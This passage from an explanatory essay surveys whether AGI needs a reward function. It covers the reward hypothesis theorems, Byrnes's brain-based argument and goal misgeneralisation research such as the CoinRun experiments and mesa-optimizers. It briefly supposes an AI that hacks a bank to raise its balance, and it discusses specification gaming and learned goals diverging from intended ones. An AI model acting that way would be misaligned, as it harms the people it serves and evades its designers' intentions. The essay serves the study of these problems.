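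Independence is the least obvious condition, and people regularly break it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to being offered the first only if a coin lands heads, so independence requires the same preference in both. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $5 million has a utility below about 1.11, and the second implies that it is higher.

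*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* shows how someone with these preferences can lose money. Before the second game, they hold the 50% chance of $1 million and pay a penny to switch to the 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin then lands so that they go on to play, they face the first choice and pay another penny to switch back. Yudkowsky allows that a person may value the feeling of certainty for its own sake, but says this doesn't fit into the theory.

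Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function ranks every option by its expected utility. This doesn't yet give a useful reward. One could define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of everything so far, but then the reward function would need to remember the entire history. Bowling and colleagues added a fifth condition on time, called temporal γ-indifference, which makes a Markov reward possible. In terms of utility, it says that:

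u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a first step, h is whatever follows, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step. A first step can therefore shrink a preference about what follows but can't reverse it. Suppose a hospital prefers a delivery to a collected tray by 10 units. If the robot first drives down a corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9 for that step, the hospital must prefer "corridor, then delivery" to "corridor, then tray" by 9 units.

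The matching-lights example violates this condition. The hospital wants red after a red light and blue after a blue light, so the first step reverses the preference. The same is true of the robot that should visit every ward exactly once.

The main theorem is that a Markov reward and a discount factor can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. The reward hypothesis is therefore neither trivially true nor simply false. Bowling and colleagues suggest that, combined with the view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the hypothesis might even make RL necessary for AI, because any system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise reward, "at least implicitly". But a machine can do this implicitly, in the same sense that Robert implicitly puts a price on a life, if its behaviour fits a reward function. It need not contain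 a reward function or have learned from one.

### Limits, risks and possibilities

Several goals that sound reasonable break one of the conditions. For example, a hospital might want as many deliveries as possible, provided that its safety score averages at least 0. Plan A makes 5 deliveries with a safety score of 0. Plan B makes 8 with a score of −1, so the hospital chooses A. Plan C makes 5 deliveries with a score of +1. If the hospital tosses a coin between A and C, it expects 5 deliveries and a safety score of 0.5. A coin toss between B and C gives an expected 6.5 deliveries and a safety score of exactly 0, so the hospital prefers it. The hospital preferred A to B, but mixing each with C reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a single reward can't generally express a limit on an average. The active inference agent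 that picked an 80% chance of reaching its target over certainty also breaks independence.

A reward function can also fail to capture a dislike of risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Its designer scores its behavior by the average total minus 4 times the variance, a measure of how much the total varies. If the agent always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 0.5. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, so the score is 1. The best action therefore depends on what the agent first received, and no reward that ignores the past can produce that dependence. Bowling and colleagues trace this to the condition on time, and as with the lights, letting the reward function see the earlier result can fix it.

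In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied these limits more systematically for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and what they called modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For each kind, they worked out when a single Markov reward can express the task and found that in most cases it can't.

One modal task is to explore a building while always remaining able to get back to the charger. Suppose a robot goes through a door and stops. In one building the door stays open, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot has seen and done the same things in both, so a reward based on its situation and actions gives the same score, but it has obeyed the instruction only in the first building. A designer who knew the building could penalise the places where the robot would get stuck, but those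 penalties would be wrong for the next building, even though the instruction is the same.

This kind of failure is harder to dismiss than the matching lights example, because people might well want an AGI to avoid irreversible mistakes. It also falls outside the preferences Bowling and colleagues consider, which are about what happens, not what might have happened.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan had such conditions in mind when they called the reward hypothesis a dogma in 2024. They wanted RL researchers to completely drop two other dogmas, studying environments more than agents and treating learning as something that ends once the agent has solved its task. They recommended only more nuance about the reward hypothesis, so that researchers would keep using rewards but remember what the hypothesis assumes about goals.

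### From a reward that exists to one that works

All of these theorems start from a task or a set of preferences already stated in full. To use the method for finding a reward, Alice must list every acceptable policy. This is easy for the matching lights, but a list for a machine that runs a hospital would already have to settle every question about what the machine should do, and converting the list into a reward would be the easy part. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues likewise requires a preference between any two gambles over histories. It shows that a suitable reward exists if those preferences are consistent, but it doesn't show how to find one for human values.

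The designer may also need to know which environment the agent will act in to choose a reward. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters more for AGI than for a warehouse robot, because an AGI is supposed to cope with environments its designers did not plan for.

The theorems also do not cover learning. Abel and colleagues say they consider only whether a reward ranks policies correctly, not how it affects an agent that is still learning what to do. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct left-or-right turns to reach a ward. A reward of +1 on arrival expresses the task perfectly, but a robot that turns at random will arrive about once in a million attempts, and until then it learns nothing from the reward. Adding a small reward for each correct turn would leave the best policy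 unchanged and make the task far easier to learn.

Abel and colleagues ran one learning experiment, in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each step. They wanted the agent to follow one of two extremely cautious policies near the fire. With a reward built by their method, it quickly learned to do so. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The custom reward worked so well partly because the researchers had built a lot of knowledge about the right behaviour into it before training.

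## The argument from the brain: a fixed reward function and hardwired routines (2016–2026)

The theorems about reward leave open what a system needs in order to learn. Several researchers have looked for an answer in the brain, which Beren Millidge called "currently our sole example of an AGI" in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022). Steven Byrnes, who has developed the argument in the most detail, concludes that an AGI built like a brain would need a reward function written by its programmers, and probably a few hardwired drives to get it started.

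Parts of the argument are older. In 2016 Adam Marblestone, who later worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, wrote a paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording. In *Asterisk*, he recalls proposing that evolution had given the brain many specialised cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals rely less on learning than AI researchers tend to assume, because their genes wire much of their behaviour into the brain. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins divided the brain into an "old brain" that supplies drives and a new one that learns a model of the world. Byrnes says Hawkins's writings pushed him towards his own view.

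### A general learner and a fixed teacher

Byrnes sets out the argument in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, a post first published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026. He claims that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the cerebellum and the hippocampus. The layout and learning algorithms of these parts are inborn, but early in life their outputs are useless to the animal, like those of a neural network with random weights. Byrnes calls them the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, is the Steering Subsystem, and genes wire most of it directly.

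Byrnes thinks that squirrels and people learn different skills mainly because their Steering Subsystems send different rewards, even though their cortices run roughly similar algorithms. In his deliberately simplified version, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human brainstem rewards high social status. He compares this to a learning program that becomes good at chess or Go depending on its reward and data.

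This step leaves out bodies and surroundings, which must account for some of the difference in skills. A program that switches from chess to Go gets a different board as well as a different reward, and a squirrel's body and surroundings differ from a person's. But these only make certain actions possible. If the cortex really starts with no preferences, something else has to make the squirrel prefer burying nuts to the other things it could do with its paws.

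An expanding dark shape overhead is often a bird, and a mouse has to run the first time it sees one. Byrnes argues that genes can't produce this reflex by connecting the visual cortex to the muscles, because the visual cortex learns from scratch. Suppose that neuron 4,017 comes to respond to bird-like shapes in one mouse but to grass in its sister, where neuron 88,250 responds to bird-like shapes instead. A gene that made neuron 4,017 trigger running would help the first mouse escape birds but make the second run from grass.

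The reflex therefore needs its own detector outside the Learning Subsystem. Mammals have one in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes vision separately from the cortex. Taste and smell also have two pathways each. The neuroscientist David Linden has called this duplication clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would put two sensory systems into an AGI.

This step is less compelling for an AGI than for a mouse. Genes have to set up the wiring before the animal learns anything, but engineers can train a network first, then find the neurons that respond to birds and connect them to an alarm. Byrnes objects to relying on such inspection because a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so its concepts would keep shifting. Engineers might have to pause it repeatedly to check the connection, and a less careful competitor would skip those checks.

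The Steering Subsystem does much more than send rewards. When an animal is short of food, Byrnes says, the subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. Only one of these responses is a reward. Other responses, such as goosebumps and vomiting, can happen without learning. He compares such routines to the "business logic" in tax software, the long list of specific rules about which form to attach for which state. The claim that AGI needs a reward function is therefore separate from the claim that it needs hardwired routines. A program with a reward function would still have no use for goosebumps if it never got cold.

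The argument so far depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, which is disputed. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that Hawkins and many researchers who build computer models of the brain agree with him. He expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to disagree, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Others describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, which would make a newborn's cortex more like a trained network than a randomly initialised one.

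Byrnes finds it suggestive that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and other learning areas, takes up a larger share of the brain in animals with more flexible behaviour. It makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures are some evidence that a large learning system matters for intelligence, but a cortex full of inborn modules could produce the same pattern.

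If Byrnes's opponents are right, the mouse might not need a second visual system to recognise birds, since its cortex could come with a bird detector in a known place. Just as much of the brain could still be innate, but the hardwired material would be inside the learner instead of beside it. That would make it much harder to distinguish the reward function from learned knowledge, and Byrnes's claims about AGI depend on that distinction.

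### Why an untrained learner might need curiosity

Byrnes imagines an AGI trying to invent a better solar cell. Once it knows a lot about the world, it will look for surprising results because experience has taught it that they lead to better solar cells, so it doesn't need to enjoy them. An AGI that has just been switched on knows nothing about solar cells or experiments, so it can't work out that exploring would be useful. Its programmers have to make exploration rewarding in itself, at least at first, to bootstrap its learning.

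Singh and colleagues' simulated agents are a small example. They opened empty boxes for half their lives because opening boxes was slightly rewarding. Byrnes says that curiosity seems essential to good performance in machine learning, and mentions the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which RL agents learned to win only after a long struggle.

Byrnes doubts that curiosity would be enough, because it has no direction. A curious program might spend eternity running Rule 110, a very simple computation that generates endlessly complicated patterns, and never look at the physical world. It might also study the shapes of clouds and ignore people. He therefore expects an AGI to need a drive to pay attention to certain things, such as human language. He cites evidence that the brainstem directs newborn babies' attention to faces and speech. For an AGI, a classifier that detects human speech might be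 enough, which he says is trivial with existing tools.

Byrnes thinks programmers could probably turn curiosity off once the AGI had learned enough, and that the attention drive might also be needed only early on. His claim is therefore that these drives are needed for training, not necessarily in a finished AGI. He puts a question mark on every example in his list of necessary drives and admits he doesn't really know what belongs there.

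Readers of the post found other gaps. One asked whether curiosity might come from the way the learner is organised instead of from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes answered that where a connection runs from one to the other, attributing the result to either side is somewhat arbitrary. Another reader suggested building the Learning Subsystem around an already trained model, such as a language model, which might have some goals from the outset and not need a reward for curiosity. Byrnes pointed to a similar plan of his own. Starting from a trained model is a serious problem for the bootstrapping argument, which assumes that an AGI starts out knowing nothing. If an AGI can start with recorded human knowledge, curiosity is only one of the ways it could begin learning.

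### How a flinch becomes attached to a word

A hardwired detector can respond to a small dark thing rushing towards the body, but it can't interpret the sentence "There's a spider on your back." People react to the sentence anyway. Marblestone presented Byrnes's explanation of how this might happen, which he called "very speculative", in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*).

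When the detector fires, the Steering Subsystem makes the person flinch and contributes a negative reward, which teaches the person to avoid the situation and the actions that led to it. Meanwhile, a group of neurons in the Learning Subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Byrnes calls such a predictor a Thought Assessor. Its inputs come from the person's learned model of the world, so they can include whichever neurons have come to represent spiders.

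A toy version has two inputs, one for the concept of a spider and one for being in a kitchen. Each has a weight that starts at 0, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the active inputs. After each event, the weight of each active input changes by half the gap between what happened (1 for a flinch, 0 for none) and the prediction.

| Event | Prediction | Flinch detector fires? | Spider weight afterwards | Kitchen weight afterwards |
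|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs at the person in the kitchen | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The person cooks, with no spider | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A spider runs at the person in the bath | 0.5 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Now somebody in the garden says "There's a spider on your back." Nothing is moving towards the person's eyes, so the hardwired detector doesn't fire. But the word "spider" activates the person's spider concept, and the predictor outputs 0.75. If the Steering Subsystem follows a fixed rule, such as a reward of −10 times the predicted flinch, hearing the sentence produces a reward of −7.5. Somebody who doesn't speak English would get no negative reward from it, although their reward function contains the same rule.

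Marblestone also gives a social example, in which he misdescribes one of Yann LeCun's theories and feels ashamed when LeCun hears about it. LeCun is an AI researcher whose proposed design for AGI includes a hardwired cost module. Genes can't contain a rule about LeCun or podcasts, but they might contain crude detectors for friendliness and status. A predictor trained on the output of those detectors could then identify which learned concepts matter.

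This scheme answers Millidge's objection that programmers can't write a goal using concepts a machine hasn't learned yet. Programmers write the rule for the flinch, and a learned predictor finds the relevant concepts and tracks them as they change.

The disadvantage is that nobody could tell from the code what the machine would find rewarding. In the toy example, the kitchen still has a weight of 0.25 after one coincidence, so being in a kitchen carries a penalty of 2.5. More experience would probably correct that, but an AGI might acquire stranger associations in situations that come up too rarely to correct them. Somebody wrote all the reward function's fixed rules, so it is explicitly specified in one sense, but it is also partly learned.

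Songbirds provide better evidence for the general idea than spiders do. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises. According to Asterisk, dopamine neurons in the bird's brain respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, and the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. No gene contains the older bird's particular song, so this reward depends on something the young bird has learned.

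Asterisk also describes a computational model of infant vision by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which shows how a few hardwired cues could lead to more complex concepts. The model's only innate visual cue for finding hands is a detector for one thing making another move, and it labels the likely source of the movement as a hand. With a built-in face detector to locate the eyes, it can then learn to tell where somebody is looking, on the assumption that people tend to look at what their hands are doing. This supports the claim that hardwired routines can help a learner, but the model doesn't test whether a learner with enough data could manage without them.

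### What the variety of brain cells shows

The genome seems too small to store a trained brain. It has about three billion letters, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes at two bits per letter (Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes), and much of it is used to keep cells alive. But it could easily store a learning algorithm and a thousand short rules. Marblestone thinks that evolution stored its knowledge in reward functions, where a single line can influence learning throughout life.

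If he is right, the parts of the brain that generate rewards should need more kinds of cell than the parts that learn. A learning network can repeat the same few components millions of times. In a hardwired circuit, particular neurons have to connect to each other without learning, and Marblestone thinks this usually requires them to make distinctive proteins by which they recognise each other.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) surveyed cell types in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*. They sampled 92 places in the brains of 55 mice, measured which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei, and sorted similar nuclei into 4,998 groups, 97% of them neurons. To compare regions, they counted how many groups it takes to account for 95% of the mapped positions in each. The midbrain had the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the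 lower parts of the brainstem. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, which used a different method to map about eight million cells, also found more than 5,000 groups.

The result surprised people who had expected the cortex to be the most varied part of the brain. One researcher had estimated that it might contain 1,000 cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain why it isn't. They propose that the number of cell types in a region follows a power law:

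types = c · (neurons)^k

In the Learning Subsystem, k is below 1, so adding neurons mostly adds copies of existing types, while in the Steering Subsystem k is above 1, so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. A region with ten times as many neurons would have only 1.26 times as many types if k were 0.1, but about 16 times as many if k were 1.2. Chen and Macosko think the low k in the Learning Subsystem helps explain how the cortex of human ancestors could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees in six million years, since this growth only required more neurons of existing types.

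Chen and Macosko's paper is a preprint, posted in February 2026 without peer review. It isn't independent support for Byrnes, because they thank him for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing. Chen and Macosko also worked on the 2023 survey, which was peer reviewed, so the cell counts are better supported than the explanation. The scaling comparison is between regions of the mouse brain and doesn't directly show how the number of cell types in any one region changed as that region grew over evolution.

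A brain region can need many cell types for reasons unrelated to reward. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal avoids breathing in its food. The cell counts are therefore stronger evidence for hardwired routines in general than for a complicated reward function. The preprint's better evidence about reward comes from experiments in which researchers stimulated specific groups of cells in rodents and produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation.

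Chen and Macosko also compare the Steering Subsystem to AlphaZero's reward for winning at chess. They say that animals need something far more elaborate because they can fail in many ways and get no second attempts. A program can lose millions of games and keep learning, so even if the preprint is right about animals, an AGI that learned mostly in simulation might work with a much simpler reward function.

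An elaborate set of fixed drives can also become outdated. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants come up at a different time, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year.

### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts everything that could go into a Steering Subsystem into three categories, which are the basis for his worries about alignment.

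| Category | Possible examples | Present in people? | Present in AGI by default, according to Byrnes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to language and people | Yes | Yes |
| B: everything else in a typical person | Compassion, guilt, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Usually | No |
| C: anything else a programmer might write | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

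Byrnes expects AGI researchers to copy the brain's learning algorithms and add category A, because that is the shortest route to a working machine. Category B includes the drives that make people care about each other. Researchers don't know how the brain produces these drives and, if he is right, don't need to know to build an AGI. For the machine's job, they will write a reward from category C, such as one for raising a bank balance if they want the AI to make money.

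Byrnes thinks this would work at first, and the AI would learn to make money by doing useful things. Once it was capable enough, it would also discover that it could borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Category C also includes drives that aren't dangerous, such as a drive to do what a human supervisor wants, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write that one. He has proposed some directions for designing safer reward functions but considers the problem unsolved.

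This argument depends on category B being separable from category A. If general intelligence required compassion, any AGI would be compassionate. Byrnes's main evidence that it doesn't is that some people have very unusual social drives and normal or high intelligence. He has known a couple of "high-functioning sociopaths" well, and says that they understood language, science and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could also answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers didn't motivate them. He also cites people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels almost no negative social emotions.

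Personal acquaintance with a few people is weak evidence, but it is hard to dispute his central observation that some intelligent people care very little about others. Knowing what is right therefore doesn't guarantee wanting to do it. If an AGI could be like such a person, high intelligence alone would not make it safe.

It is less clear whether social drives are unnecessary for intelligence. Byrnes concedes that the sociopaths he has in mind have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. He suspects that their brains have the usual social circuits with some drives set extremely low, and thinks it implausible that the circuits are missing altogether. A weak drive might still be enough to get a baby interested in faces and voices, after which ordinary learning could take over.

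The groups he lists also differ in which drives are missing or altered. This suggests that no single social drive is essential, but it doesn't show that a person could do without all of them.

Another difficulty is that everybody on the list grew up among people with ordinary social instincts, who talked to them, taught them and wrote the books they read. Nobody knows whether a population of only sociopaths would have developed language or science. This may not matter for an AGI, because human language and science already exist. But the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Byrnes draws, which is that a mind can become generally intelligent with very little compassion if it learns from a society that has plenty.

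Chen and Macosko are more hopeful about copying the brain. They suggest that alignment is hard partly because AI systems lack the many opposing drives that keep one another in check in animals. The same sociopaths are a reason for caution, because they have most of the drives other people have, including hunger, pain and fear, and these don't make them care about anyone else.

### Hawkins's map on a table

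Hawkins shares Byrnes's picture of the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex has no goals of its own and is no more dangerous than a map. Greed and the urge to survive come from the old brain. Since Hawkins is trying to reproduce only the cortex, he sees no reason to expect a catastrophic accident.

Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build an AGI from a cortex alone. According to Byrnes, Hawkins expects future AGIs to include some equivalent of the old brain but says little about how to design it. The safety of the combined system depends on the old-brain equivalent. This reply to Hawkins is convincing, because a map becomes dangerous when somebody wants to use it for harm.

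This argument is less convincing against someone who would build only the learner. One of Byrnes's readers suggested doing that and directing the learner with something very different from a biological drive, such as a typed prompt. The prompt would then supply the goal, and the system would not need a reward function while it worked. Byrnes would answer that a brain-like learner doesn't do anything until reward has taught it to, as with a game-playing program whose reward is always zero. He exempts language models, which he thinks learn to act by imitation, in a way that has no biological equivalent.

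Hawkins and Byrnes also disagree about where people's better motives come from. Hawkins writes that "we", the intelligent model in the neocortex, are trapped in a body largely under the control of an "ignorant brute". Byrnes points out that this contradicts Hawkins's claim that the model has no goals, since without goals it would not long for a better future or resent the brute for standing in its way. Byrnes concludes that the wish for justice comes from the Steering Subsystem just as hunger does, even if it reaches consciousness through many more learned concepts.

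Byrnes's evidence is partly philosophical. A cortex that learns only by predicting its senses can find out how things are, but he accepts David Hume's view that no set of facts about how things are implies how they ought to be. His biological evidence is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control friendly behaviour, such as parenting, and others that control aggression. He expects the same to be true of people, which seems likely for parental care. The link from such cells to a wish for justice among strangers is much less direct, and Byrnes does not claim to have traced all of it.

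### Does the brain have a fixed reward?

In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researcher decides what counts as a reward, but animals in the wild have nobody to do this for them. In their 2019 review *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield treat this as an open problem for theories that describe animals as reinforcement learners. They ask how reward functions arise in nature and why the value of the same thing changes so much with context. They discuss theories on which animals track their current and desired internal states and try to reduce the difference.

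Suppose an animal's desired water level is 10 and a drink adds 3. If its level is 4, the drink reduces the gap from 6 to 3. If its level is 9, the same drink takes it to 12 and increases the gap from 1 to 2. The drink is therefore worth 3 in the first case and −1 in the second, so no fixed value could fit both.

Byrnes can accept this, because a rule that rewards the animal for reducing the distance is itself a fixed reward function with the state of the body as one of its inputs. He says much the same about hunger, which changes what the Steering Subsystem rewards. So this version of the objection only shows that a reward function based on the outside world alone would be too simple.

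Learned goals are harder to explain with a fixed reward function. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours is disappointed with 4:01, while one who hoped only to finish is delighted. Genes do not specify the four-hour target. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports that people's goals play a fundamental role in how they compute value. It describes an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which participants learned about several options and occasionally rated either how much reward they expected from an option or how they felt about it. Those who rated expected reward were later less influenced by the context in which they had encountered an option than those who rated their feelings. Although the payments were external, what participants treated as rewarding depended partly on where the experimenters had directed their attention.

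Byrnes could say that the runner's goal grew out of innate drives, perhaps for status, through predictors like the one for spiders. That may be true, but the more learning his account allows between a drive and a goal, the harder it is to think of an observation that would count against it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning (RL) at all. The strongest evidence that it does is that some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. An animal that expects a reward of 3 and gets 5 has an error of +2, which it can use to raise its estimate next time. Marblestone says that this fits an animal that learns a value function, and that the basal ganglia probably do a simple form of RL with a small set of possible actions. He said he didn't know the full picture.

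The evidence doesn't point to a single reward signal, either. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different part of the region where the fly learns associations. In Byrnes's own account, a person's reward can depend on what they are thinking, for example when they have just heard the word "spider". A Markov reward could represent this only if the situation included the person's thoughts. So the brain may be a reinforcement learner in the broad sense that reward changes its behaviour, without resembling the agents that the theorems describe. Supporters of active inference go further and explain the same behaviour with expectations instead of rewards.

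### Other reasons why people learn quickly

Patel began his interview by asking why people can do so much more than language models after seeing far less data. Marblestone guesses that AI researchers have neglected the brain's many specialised reward functions and relied on simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. Other explanations for this gap don't depend on reward.

An adult who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent many years learning to see, judge distances and follow instructions. The car, the road signs and the lessons are also designed for human learners. If evolution provides something like pretraining, people have a head start even at birth. Much of what people know took longer than a lifetime to discover, even when a child can learn it in an afternoon. Patel mentions a kind of bean that is poisonous unless prepared in about ten exact steps. He credits the anthropologist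 Joseph Henrich and others with the idea that societies find such methods by trial and error over generations.

Byrnes responds to the related argument that intelligence depends on a body and a society as well as a brain. He points out that the writer Christopher Nolan was quadriplegic all his life, and that programmers could give an AGI a virtual body if it turned out to need one. On society, he replies that people created language and science themselves over thousands of years, and he thinks billions of brain-like AGIs could do the same. This is a fair reply to the claim that a brain-like AGI couldn't work, but it doesn't show that people learn quickly because of reward functions.

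To find out how much the reward matters, researchers would need to compare learners with the same data and learning algorithm but different rewards. Singh and colleagues did this in a grid of 36 squares, and the choice of reward made a large difference. Nobody can run this comparison with children, and Marblestone himself wants to map the entire mouse brain before he trusts any answer.

### Arguing from one example

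Even if Byrnes is right about every part of the brain, his account would show only that one kind of general intelligence has a reward function and hardwired routines, not that every kind must. He thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem to guide it. If so, people, mice and birds probably inherited this arrangement from the same ancestors, and its presence in all three is not independent evidence that intelligence needs reward.

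Natural selection also favored built-in drives for reasons unrelated to intelligence. An animal must breathe, eat and avoid predators from birth to leave descendants. Any brain that evolved would therefore have some hardwired routines, whether or not they helped it to think. Computers don't face this pressure, because engineers can keep them supplied with electricity while they learn.

Byrnes's conclusion is reasonable for an AGI that copies the brain's learning algorithm. Extending it to AGI in general depends on his belief that language models won't lead to AGI. In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone acknowledges that many AI researchers disagree with that belief, and that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

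## Why a learned goal can differ from the reward (2019–2026)

Even the right reward function would not settle which goal an AGI learns. Training can only compare behaviour in the situations that come up during training, and several goals may fit all of them. Suppose every package the hospital robot carries during training is for the ward at the end of the corridor. "Take the package to the ward on the label" and "take the package to the end of the corridor" then earn +10 on exactly the same trips, and more trips like these won't separate them. The robot will learn whichever goal its network picks up more easily, and nobody will find out which until there is a package for a ward halfway along. The reward function would correctly score a wrong delivery at 0, but if training has ended, that score no longer changes the robot.

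Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. It differs from specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a flawed reward function. A system with a misgeneralised goal scores badly in new situations, even though the reward function may be correct.

### An objective nobody wrote

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked out much of the theory before anybody had a clear example. They begin with a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible caps for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Image classifiers usually don't search either. But training might also produce a network that does, by comparing possible plans and choosing those that score best on a measure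 represented inside the network. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Its internal measure is the mesa-objective, and the measure that training uses is the base objective, which in RL is normally the expected return.

Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. Suppose an agent learns to get through mazes in which every door is red, with this reward:

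base objective = 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise

In those mazes, a second objective gives identical scores:

alternative = 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise

If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it might go to a door or to a red object. Either would be consistent with perfect performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective "inner alignment", and the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intend "outer alignment". Most attempts to write or learn a better reward function address outer alignment.

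Mesa-optimizers complicate the claim that a finished AGI must contain an explicit reward function. A mesa-optimizer chooses plans using an explicit scoring rule that no programmer specified. Because this rule doesn't train anything, it is closer to a utility function than to a reward function. A network trained only to reduce a loss could in principle acquire such a rule too.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer evolution as an example. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people have other goals and may decide not to have children. The researchers call this an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One difficulty is that evolution also gave people hunger, pain and other signals to learn from, so somebody who ignores genetic fitness may still be following their own reward function fairly closely. Hubinger and colleagues also say the conditions under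 which training would produce a mesa-optimizer are very poorly understood.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first experimental demonstrations came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, conference version 2022). The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

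They found the same pattern in three other games:

| Game | What earned reward | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
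| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

It is debatable whether the agent in the maze with a line made a mistake, because its training never settled whether the colour or the shape mattered. Collecting keys is a clearer mistake. It was a useful step towards opening chests when keys were scarce, but the agent kept doing it when half the keys were useless.

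An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and continued past it to the right.

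Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is a "device" that responds to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. If the agent scores badly and the goal explanation makes its path more probable, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The goal explanation was millions of times more probable for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, while the device explanation did better for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in environments much more complicated than a grid.

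More varied training can fix the problem. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze with cheese, however, the agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

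But designers can vary only what they think to vary. CoinRun's designers built the game to test how well agents generalise, yet they put the coin in the same place in every level. A hospital might contain thousands of such coincidences.

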